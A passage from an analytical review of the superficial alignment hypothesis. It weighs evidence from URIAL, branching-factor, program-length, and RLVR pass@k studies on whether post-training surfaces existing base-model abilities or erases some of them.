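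This is good evidence that base models already have most of what an ordinary assistant needs, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding and mathematics may still require tuning. It is much weaker evidence that tuning preserves factual knowledge. If a 250-token answer depends on one figure, getting that figure wrong would lower the agreement by less than half a percentage point. The test also covers only the chat model's most likely answer, so it can't detect whether a fact has disappeared from the next hundred most likely answers.

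The paper itself contains signs of loss. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, base Mistral 7B with URIAL gave the new name, while the tuned version denied any change. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on Llama 13B. Fine-tuning on one set of instructions cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3. Another set cut its score on a group of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. Many of those tasks are multiple choice, so 2.8 is worse than guessing, and the model may have answered in a form the grader didn't accept. The Facebook answer is hard to explain that way, but it is a single example.

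### Whether the missing answers were worth having

Lake and colleagues address loss more directly, because they examined what the base model wrote and the chat model left out. They took five samples per question from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, using 434 questions on disputed matters and 50 open-ended ones, such as how to improve one's time management. The chat model repeated itself more. On the disputed questions, two of its answers shared an average of 36% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 17% for the base model. But its answers were also far longer (412 words, compared with 37).

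GPT-4 then rated how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers containing a lot that the chat model had left out were usually unhelpful. On the disputed questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model tended to present both sides. Lake and colleagues conclude that the variety previously spread across the base model's answers now appeared within individual chat answers, and that what disappeared was mostly not useful.

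The ratings don't fully support the second half of that conclusion. GPT-4 scored the helpfulness of each base answer as a whole, so a good idea in a rambling answer would have counted as unhelpful. Five samples can also easily miss a rare answer. If the base model gives an answer 2% of the time, five samples will miss it on about nine questions out of ten. Lake and colleagues also caution that they tested open models of at most 7 billion parameters, and that much larger ones may behave differently.

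In the second half of the study, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model imitate the chat model. They started with URIAL's examples, replaced the answers with ones the chat model had written, and then chose examples similar to the test question. The most successful prompts also included a summary of the chat model's answer to that question. With these prompts, the closest of five base samples had a vocabulary overlap with the chat model's answer of 33% on the open-ended questions and 31% on the disputed ones. The chat model's overlap with itself was 34% and 36%.

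Those summaries weaken the result a good deal, because they make the test measure style more than knowledge. A base model that has just read a summary of an answer only needs to expand it, so its success doesn't show that it would have come up with the content. Lake and colleagues did have a reason to include them. There are dozens of good tips on time management, and without a summary, a base model that offered different but equally good ones would have scored badly on shared vocabulary.

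The comparison also appears to use the best of five samples from the base model but the average for the chat model, which favours the base model. URIAL is better evidence on this point because it uses the same three examples for every question, and they reveal nothing about the answer.

### Narrow paths in the base model

Yang and colleagues measured the narrowing per token. They define the branching factor as exp(H/N), where H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's distribution over continuations of N tokens. This is roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step, so a model that always picked evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Because the factor compounds, halving it over ten tokens divides the effective number of continuations by 2^10, or 1,024.

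They estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that ranged from exam questions to stories. Tuning cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Tuning made more difference than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested whether tuning had created these narrow paths or only led the model to them. They had the base model Llama 3 70B write answers, and whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word before the base model continued. Most of these words came early in the answer. A short opening in the style of an assistant was enough to quickly lower the base model's branching factor, much as tuning does.

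One objection is that the nudging words come from a tuned model. A small model can pass on only limited knowledge, but a single word can still determine the content of an answer, as "No" does at the start of a reply to a yes-or-no question. The nudges also come where the base model is least certain, so the design may account for some of the drop.

Inserted text doesn't always narrow what follows. When the researchers replaced part of a model's own output with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply in both base and tuned models before falling again, so the wording of the nudges probably matters. The nudging experiment is still reasonable evidence that a base model already contains predictable, assistant-like continuations and that it takes very little to reach them.

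When asked for something random, such as a number, tuned models tend to give one favourite answer repeatedly. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that a "seed" in the base model predicts which answer this will be, as one would expect if tuning amplifies an existing preference. However, a seed from one family's base model also predicted the favourite in another model family, so the preference may come from the task and from data the families share.

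Yang and colleagues also measured how much each stage of post-training narrows a model. On story writing, supervised fine-tuning accounted for the larger drop in OLMo 2 7B (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO accounted for the larger drop in OLMo 2 13B (25.6%, against 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning). In a third pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 2.17. These results make it harder to rely on the reweighting formula, because supervised fine-tuning, which often narrows a model most, has no KL penalty.

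We also can't tell from a low branching factor whether rare answers survive. The researchers sampled with a top-p setting of 0.9, so an answer that had become 100 times rarer would look much the same as one that had vanished.

### Imitating and retaining

Most of these experiments take something the tuned model writes and test whether the base model could have written it. The argument about capability losses depends on the reverse test, which is whether the tuned model can still do what the base model could.

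Success at the first doesn't imply success at the second. If a base model could write ten kinds of poem and training left it able to write only sonnets, the base model could still imitate the tuned model perfectly with a suitable prompt. It would rank the tuned model's words highly, and a few nudges would get it to write sonnets. Every test of this kind would support the hypothesis, even though the tuned model had lost nine kinds of poem. Lake and colleagues' coverage ratings are a partial exception, since they start from the base model's answers. But they compare those answers with what the chat model writes by default, and don't test whether the chat model could supply the missing material on request.

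In the ideal case, the tuning can be reversed by multiplying the tuned model's probabilities by exp(−βr) and renormalising. This restores the base model's probabilities, so the third answer in the table goes from 0.0005 back to 0.05. Real training isn't guaranteed to be reversible in this way. Raising the sampling temperature isn't a substitute, because it makes every unlikely token more likely, including nonsense. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found a higher temperature could not recover the diversity lost in training.

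Lake and colleagues suggest a sensible standard for the first direction, which is that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. A defender should accept the same standard for the tuned model. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training allows something close to that test. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 almost never followed both sides when told to, so by this standard it had lost the capacity.

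Yet after brief fine-tuning on identifying which answer matched which side, the model's success rate on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%. It mostly kept its trained preference when not asked for a particular side. Some partly trained models that no longer chose the opposing option in multiple-choice questions could still argue for it in their own words. A defender needs evidence like this, which shows that an ability the model had before training survived it. The identification questions closely resembled the original instructions, though, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The experiment also concerned values, which may persist through training better than facts such as the area of a lake.

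## The view that the hypothesis must be made precise first

The Gemma 3 losses refute the selection claim if it means that post-training only chooses among formats, but they may not if it means that post-training chooses among answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think this kind of ambiguity is the hypothesis's main problem. Supporters have defended the hypothesis with seemingly unrelated arguments, and critics have attacked it using their own definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne's group proposes to settle the meaning first by measuring the length of computer programs.

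An early critic of the LIMA paper ran into the same difficulty in the forum post *MetaAI*, which attacks the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a base model. In the discussion below the post, the critic calls the hypothesis "a bit vague" and concedes that Zhou and colleagues never explain what counts as sufficient. LIMA gave safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and whether this supports the corollary or counts against it depends on whether that rate is good enough or an assistant has to be safe nearly every time.

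### Results that both sides can claim

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, multi-step questions, coding or instruction following. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

with a different constant b for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, for instance from 30% to 48%. A power law never levels off (although accuracy has to stop at 100%), and the researchers took the continuing gains as a sign that pretraining had not supplied all of the models' capabilities.

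A defender of the hypothesis can use the same curves to support it. Whichever base model was better at a task stayed better after fine-tuning, and larger models gained more from additional examples. We would expect both if the examples drew on skills from pretraining.

In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths version's only 0.24% of the time. A critic of the hypothesis will say that a model can pick up the style without the skill, while a defender will say that a thousand examples of the right kind were enough to bring out a lot of skill.

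The experiment on new knowledge is a little clearer. Raghavendra's group collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. They then asked questions that combined the news with an older fact, such as who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. In a version first trained on multi-step reasoning data with no recent news, it rose from 27% to 55%. That version's 27% before training on the news suggests that some questions were guessable. The gains show that fine-tuning can add facts, which refutes only the group's stricter wording of the origin claim. The effect of the reasoning training is harder to classify. It may have taught the model a new capability, or only a habit of writing out the steps, which helped it use what it already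 knew.

### Drawing the line at the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) supplies a definition that the hypothesis lacked. It counts knowledge as superficial if retraining only a language model's final output layer can supply it. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and the output layer multiplies that list by a matrix to give every possible next token a score. All the processing that relates tokens to one another happens in the earlier layers, which stay fixed.

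Chen and colleagues trained the output layer of base Llama 2 to match the predictions of the chat version. This eliminated harmful answers on a safety test, where the base 7B model had given them 66% of the time. On GSM8K, the 7B model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, while its chat version scored 23.0%. The 13B model rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, while its chat version scored 32.4%. Retraining the output layer therefore produced over half of the improvement in mathematics, and they conclude that alignment is largely but not wholly superficial.

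One of their examples shows how much depends on the definition. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, each at a different price per dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new output layer, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens and laid out the steps neatly, but got the final sum wrong by 200 dollars. The chat model got it right. By the output-layer definition, only the arithmetic slip reveals a lack of deeper knowledge. Learning to multiply before adding counts as a matter of style, though many people would call it reasoning.

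The definition also has an odd consequence for losses. Laubrock eliminated an ability in Apertus by swapping in the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned model. Under the definition, that loss would count as deep even if one sentence in the prompt could reverse it.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information it takes to get a good performance out of a model, wherever in the model the change falls. They start by defining a task T as a set of possible inputs with a probability for each, a set of possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over inputs drawn from the task. The complexity of the task at performance δ is then

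C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ },

the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ. This extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks with many inputs and room for error. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without any outside help would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English as well as do the sums.

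Now suppose that the program may read the weights θ of a language model free of charge. The length of the shortest program that reaches δ under this rule is the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b,

that is, if some program of at most b bits gets a score of δ out of it.

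The restated hypothesis is that a base model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with b fairly small and δ fairly high. The researchers found no principled way to choose b and δ, so they plot the best score they can get at each program length and don't set a cut-off.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they built many short ones and kept the best. Each is a Python script, and existing software libraries don't count toward its length. Some of the programs put a few worked examples in the prompt. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them at run time, or store an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They compress the stored text using the model itself, so an example that the model already predicts well takes up few bits. The work of finding a program doesn't count toward its length.

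The usual arguments for the hypothesis can then be compared by program length. LIMA's thousand examples, URIAL's prompt and other researchers' small adapters are all short programs. In the experiments, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, stored examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

### How short the programs were

With an empty prompt, the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. If that program was prompt-based, 3,704 of its bits were overhead for the script, and only about 650 were left for the worked examples.

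Other tasks gave similar results. With 3,992 bits, Olmo3 7B's score for translating English into French rose from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as avoiding commas, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one.

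Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. Base Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. They read this as measuring what it means for post-training to bring out knowledge from pretraining.

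Their most dramatic figure is probably much too high. Base SmolLM3 needed a program of 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score. Its 3 billion weights take up nearly as much space at 16 bits each, so the program was presumably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But the researchers put the training set at only about 3 × 10^7 bits. A program that stored the training set and repeated the fine-tuning should get the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Post-training would still shorten that program by a factor of thousands.

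Post-training that surfaces old knowledge may not account for the whole drop, for two further reasons. First, both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. If it does, post-training partly moved the examples from the program into the weights. Second, most of their experiments take the base model from the end of the first stage of pretraining. If this comparison does too, the drop includes the effect of the later pretraining stages, which for SmolLM3 covered another 3.2 trillion tokens.

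### The replies to the critics

Raghavendra's group and Lambert took the hypothesis to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that how much information a task requires depends on how well one wants to do it. Olmo3 32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, but none of their longer programs did much better, and the last few points may require far more information. On this account, the power law is just a length–performance curve, since a program that stores more examples is longer.

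This is a good answer to the objection that slow improvement refutes the hypothesis. But it means giving up the corollary, because whether a thousand examples are enough now depends on the target. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Because b, δ and the number of tasks that count as "many" are unspecified, almost any curve that rises early would fit.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is a poor way to find short programs. In Olmo3 7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. The length is unsurprising, because the output layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has over 100 million weights. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can express.

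That seems right but incomplete. The output-layer test was at least an attempt to separate format from content, which program length does not do. A 600-bit prompt could be a request for a sonnet or for a proof by induction. The restated hypothesis therefore keeps something close to the origin claim but drops the selection claim, the one that the capability losses threaten.

The evidence about where a capability comes from also has gaps. Every measured program length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. Nobody can estimate C(T_δ), the length without a model, with any confidence, so the experiments don't establish how much of the saving is due to the model. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

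### Losses as added program length

The restated hypothesis is about how easily a base model can be adapted. A tuned model that had forgotten every lake, stadium and band would not refute it, because the base model would be as adaptable as before. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not discuss such losses, so the rest of this argument is inferred from their definitions.

A natural way to express a loss is as the extra program length that a task needs after post-training:

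added length = C(T_δ | tuned) − C(T_δ | base).

A positive result means that post-training has made the task harder to access, while a negative one, which their estimates suggest for GSM8K and IFEval, means that it has made the task easier to access. The selection claim could then be restated in a testable form, as the claim that the added length is at most some small number of bits for most tasks. The added length has an upper limit in any case, because a program could include the difference between the two sets of weights and use it to rebuild the base model.

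Added length could also help distinguish suppression from erasure. Suppose that a tuned model can no longer give the areas of lakes. If the areas are suppressed, one prompt or small adapter might restore them all, and it would be about as long for 10,000 lakes as for 100. If they are erased, the added program has to supply each area. Assume that areas are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000 square kilometres, and that an answer within 5% counts as correct. About 115 such answers cover the whole range, so each area takes about 7 bits, plus some for indexing. Excluding indexing, that is about 700 bits for 100 lakes and 70,000 for 10,000. With only 100 lakes, storing the answers could take fewer bits than a prompt that restores them, so a small test could not distinguish the two cases.

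Finding such a program is the hard part, and another way of counting bits may be more practical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from n training examples that also helps it with new ones:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ is the number of bits the model needs to encode answer y_i to question x_i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the average number that the finished model needs for a new answer. Suppose a model starts at 3 bits per answer and ends at 1 bit. If it drops to 1 bit after five examples, the excess is about 10 bits, however long training continues. If it stays at 3 bits for 5,000 examples before improving, the excess is 10,000 bits. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real models and reports that eliciting an existing ability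 takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

To examine a capability loss, one could run Zheng and colleagues' recovery test on the tuned model, with lakes in place of invented people, and count the bits needed for recovery. Full recovery with a few bits would suggest that the capability had been suppressed.

Both measures can easily miss the losses in dispute. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs saves only π · Δ bits on average, and the same holds for forgetting. If 2% of the questions in a quiz concern rare facts, a model that forgets all of them loses at most two percentage points, and a program that aims for 80% accuracy may not need to be any longer. For the measures to detect this loss, the task would have to consist entirely of rare facts.

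Unusual solutions raise a different problem, because program length doesn't reflect running time. If post-training makes a correct proof 100 times rarer, a program that keeps sampling until a proof checker accepts the result is no longer than before, but it takes about 100 times as long to run. The scoring rule would also have to reward several different solutions to the same problem, because a rule that scores one answer at a time, as the rewards in RLVR do, can't detect lost alternatives.

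The comparisons in Vergara-Browne and colleagues cover mathematics, instruction following, translation and e-SNLI, a language-inference dataset, but none isolates rare facts or unusual solutions. Khalil and Mourad came closer when they changed only the weights in their contest system and the Gemma 3 scores fell. Their result shows a lower score at a fixed program length, but it doesn't show how much longer a program would have to be to make up the difference. The addition might be one more line in the prompt or a table of every missing area.

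Raghavendra and colleagues mention one case in which a tuned model was harder to adapt. They considered using Llama 3 8B Instruct in their news experiment, but it persistently refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff. Raising the learning rate to overcome the refusals damaged its behaviour in other ways, so they left the model out. They thought unlearning methods might remove the refusals, but did not test this.

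## Whether pass@k narrowing shows lost ability or rarer correct answers

The most detailed evidence of capability loss comes from mathematics and programming, because a program can easily check thousands of sampled answers. Yue and colleagues used problems from both fields to compare models before and after RLVR. Most later work on the question responds to their paper, whose final version dates from November 2025.

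### The crossover

For the mathematics tests, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each against a version that another group had trained by RLVR alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. The benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition for strong school students. All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Each model had 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24.

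Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Base models often respond to such prompts with badly formatted text or nonsense, so the setup, if anything, favoured the RLVR models.

On every benchmark, the RLVR models led at k = 1 and the base models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

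The curves for programming and for questions about images looked similar. But the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned, so the results show only what RLVR does to a tuned model.

To see how the narrowing develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. They used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

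| Training steps | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | Training-set pass@1 | Training-set pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

On the test problems, the first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The choice of algorithm also made a small difference. With three of the six algorithms tested, pass@256 on these problems ended slightly above the base model's. So the crossover is a common result of RLVR, but its size depends a good deal on when training stops.

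The paper also defines a sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. For GRPO at 150 steps, the gap is 69.1 − 25.1 = 44 points, and it stayed above 40 for all six algorithms. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that RLVR is still far from making the base model's occasional successes reliable. The gap is a useful measure of unused potential but a poor measure of loss. Between steps 150 and 450 it shrank from 44 points to 40.8, which looks like progress, but over the same steps the model stopped solving some problems it had solved before.

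### Rarer or absent

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. A base model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 2%. After RLVR, the model solves A in 95% of attempts and B in 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Base, A | Base, B | Base average | Tuned, A | Tuned, B | Tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
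| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The tuned model is three times as good at one attempt, falls behind at the seventh, and is far behind at 256. An experimenter who stopped at 256 would probably report that the tuned model can no longer solve B, because that many attempts would contain no correct solution about 77% of the time. But at 4,096 attempts the tuned model solves B about 98% of the time, so the solution had become 20 times rarer but had not disappeared.

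A crossover at finite k therefore doesn't show whether a correct answer is rare or absent. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.16% at the 95% confidence level. With 1,024 attempts, the limit is about 0.29%. Repeated sampling also can't distinguish rare answers from absent ones when the question is about a fact.

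The top-p setting can hide a solution just as it can hide a rare fact. RLVR raises the probability of a model's most likely next tokens, so a top-p of 0.95 discards more of the others. Raising k can't reveal a solution that depends on a discarded token, but changing the sampler might.

Yue and colleagues tested one such change by raising the RLVR model's temperature until its answers were as unpredictable overall as the base model's, which on one benchmark meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The RLVR model did slightly better at large k but still trailed the base model, so lower randomness explains only part of the narrowing. The test doesn't show that the RLVR model has lost the ability to produce the missing solutions, because a higher temperature also introduces more mistakes.

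Someone limited to 256 attempts will usually fail to get a correct answer to B, whether the model has lost the ability to solve it or correct answers have only become rarer. The difference matters for the hypothesis, and a recovery experiment like that of Zheng and colleagues, with brief retraining on problems other than B, could help tell the two apart. Yue's group did not run one, so their results establish that some solutions became much rarer but not that any were erased.

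### Support for one claim, strain on the other

The crossover supports the origin claim. If RLVR had taught the models to solve new problems, the trained models should have stayed ahead at large k. On AIME24, the trained 7B model solved no problems that its base model didn't. Among 51 coding problems whose results the paper lists, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't and failed four that the base model solved.

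Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model could have written the RLVR model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P over a text's tokens, so a low value means that the text is predictable to the model. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of two AIME24 problems. The RLVR model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own responses.

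They conclude that all the reasoning the RLVR model uses was already in the base model. Two problems are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and perplexity can easily miss the step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution contains one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The lists of solved problems are better evidence, because they don't depend on averaging over tokens.

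The evidence is worse for the selection claim, especially the results on the training problems. Pass@256 on those problems fell from 67.2 to 64.3, a net loss of nearly 60 problems out of 2,000, whereas ideal reweighting would have raised it. These runs had no KL penalty, but that doesn't seem to explain the loss, since adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

A defender of the strict selection claim could still reply that a shared prompt doesn't force two models to answer in the same format. Suppose the base model solved B only by working through a long list of cases, and training made such answers 20 times rarer. B's success rate would fall from 2% to 0.1% even if nothing else had changed. But the defender would have to count a way of approaching a problem as a format, and most mathematicians would call it part of the solution.

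### Lucky guesses

All of this assumes that a correct final answer means the model solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models guess more than RLVR models do, part of their lead at large k may come from lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written out before it) are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with a version of it trained with RLVR. There were too many solutions for people to check, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times.

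The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study, but the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks because the base model solved most of their problems within a few tries. Even by CoT-Pass@K, RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, where Yue's group had found the 9% gap. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

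Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model answered 25 of these and gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The RLVR model answered 25, with valid reasoning for 23. For AIME24, they first removed 12 problems that the base model sometimes got right without reasoning. On the hardest of the rest, the base model had valid reasoning for five of seven problems, with one more unclear, and the RLVR model for four of six. Guessing seems to have helped both models about equally, though a lead of one or two problems is weak evidence.

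The two checks may disagree because they used different models. Human reviewers read solutions from a 7B pair, while the automatic judge assessed a 32B pair whose RLVR version was one of the strongest available. The standards also differed. Wen's group requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a model that skips steps fails even if its method is sound. Learning to write out every step would raise such a model's CoT-Pass@K even if it learned no new mathematics. Under the hypothesis, post-training teaches exactly this kind of change in presentation, so part of the RLVR model's lead could come from format.

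RLVR also narrowed the range of programming problems that models solved, and guessing can't explain that result, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess. Guessing probably does explain some of the base models' lead on the AIME, though RLVR models benefit from it too. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

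### How training loses solutions that it rewards

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations for why some correct answers become rarer even when every correct answer earns a reward. Both attribute this to the way training works with small samples.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most training effort goes into problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is about 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^-15 of 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still pushes the model toward the solutions it already produces most often, and the effects spread to other problems through the shared weights.

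The argument is slightly overstated, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will also produce a correct answer in about one of every 25 groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But the experiments support it. In a 20-epoch run with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% after the fifth epoch to 37.7% at the end, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts were solved at least once after training, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Chance alone would produce some changes in both directions, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of yielding no correct answers in a set of 256 attempts and a 40% chance of yielding at least one.

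A second experiment is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, so each update only made those wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop could be larger when there were more successes.

This result is also some of the best evidence for the origin claim, because the updates were designed to contain no correct solution that the model could copy. The extra solutions must have come from what the model already had, once training had made some of the wrong answers less likely.

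*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026, a different Zhou from the LIMA paper's) gives the other explanation, which concerns problems like B that the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to find a solution. For B, all eight attempts in a group are wrong 85% of the time. Such a group has no effect in GRPO, because every answer's reward equals the average. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps making the model more confident in general. If the correct solution to B becomes too rare before training has reinforced it a few times, the model settles on a wrong kind of answer.

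Zhou points out that the reweighting formula predicts the opposite. With β at 5 and a reward of 1 for correct answers, it would raise B from 2% to about 75%. If B instead falls to 0.1%, the cause is that training drew too few samples to include the solution, not the reward.

In the idealised version of this account, the model ends up giving B's correct solutions zero probability, so no number of attempts would produce one. Zhou presents this as a simplification of where training ends and does not claim to prove that GRPO gets there. The experiments need confirmation because the scores for the base model and one of the three GRPO runs are identical to those Yue's group published, although the GRPO training setups differed. The tables also list more lost problems among the rarely solved ones alone (654) than among all problems (201).

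The two papers recommend almost opposite remedies for problems on which all eight attempts fail. Yuan and colleagues concentrate training on them, while Zhou keeps the model close to the base model on them and trains normally on the rest. Both remedies could work, because Yuan's reduces the training that causes the loss and Zhou's protects the problems affected by it. On either account, the loss is a side effect that better training could largely avoid. The full method from Yuan's group kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four benchmarks tested, while an ordinary policy-gradient run lost 8.5 points on Minerva and 9.8 on a set of olympiad problems. RLVR can therefore raise pass@1 without losing these solutions, although this method scored slightly lower on pass@1 than the best alternative.

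Neither account establishes whether the solutions lost in an ordinary training run are suppressed or erased. A little retraining should recover them if the model now just assigns higher probability to wrong answers, but it may not if the shared weights have changed enough.

### Models that pull ahead as k grows

Not every model trained by reinforcement learning falls behind at large k. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that can search a small set of paragraphs before it answers. Some of their questions required two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director. They trained the model with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 of these two-step questions, allowing up to five searches per attempt.

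The trained model did slightly worse than the starting model with a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 attempts (81% against 77%), the reverse of the crossover in mathematics. It solved five questions that the starting model had missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the starting model had solved. In all five, the starting model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the second search.

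These numbers are small, and if training made no difference, six changes would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, three questions changed in each direction. Comparison questions, which need two separate searches, also split five to one, and the combined split of ten to two is harder to explain by chance. But a version of the model saved 150 training steps earlier led by only one point on each kind of question.

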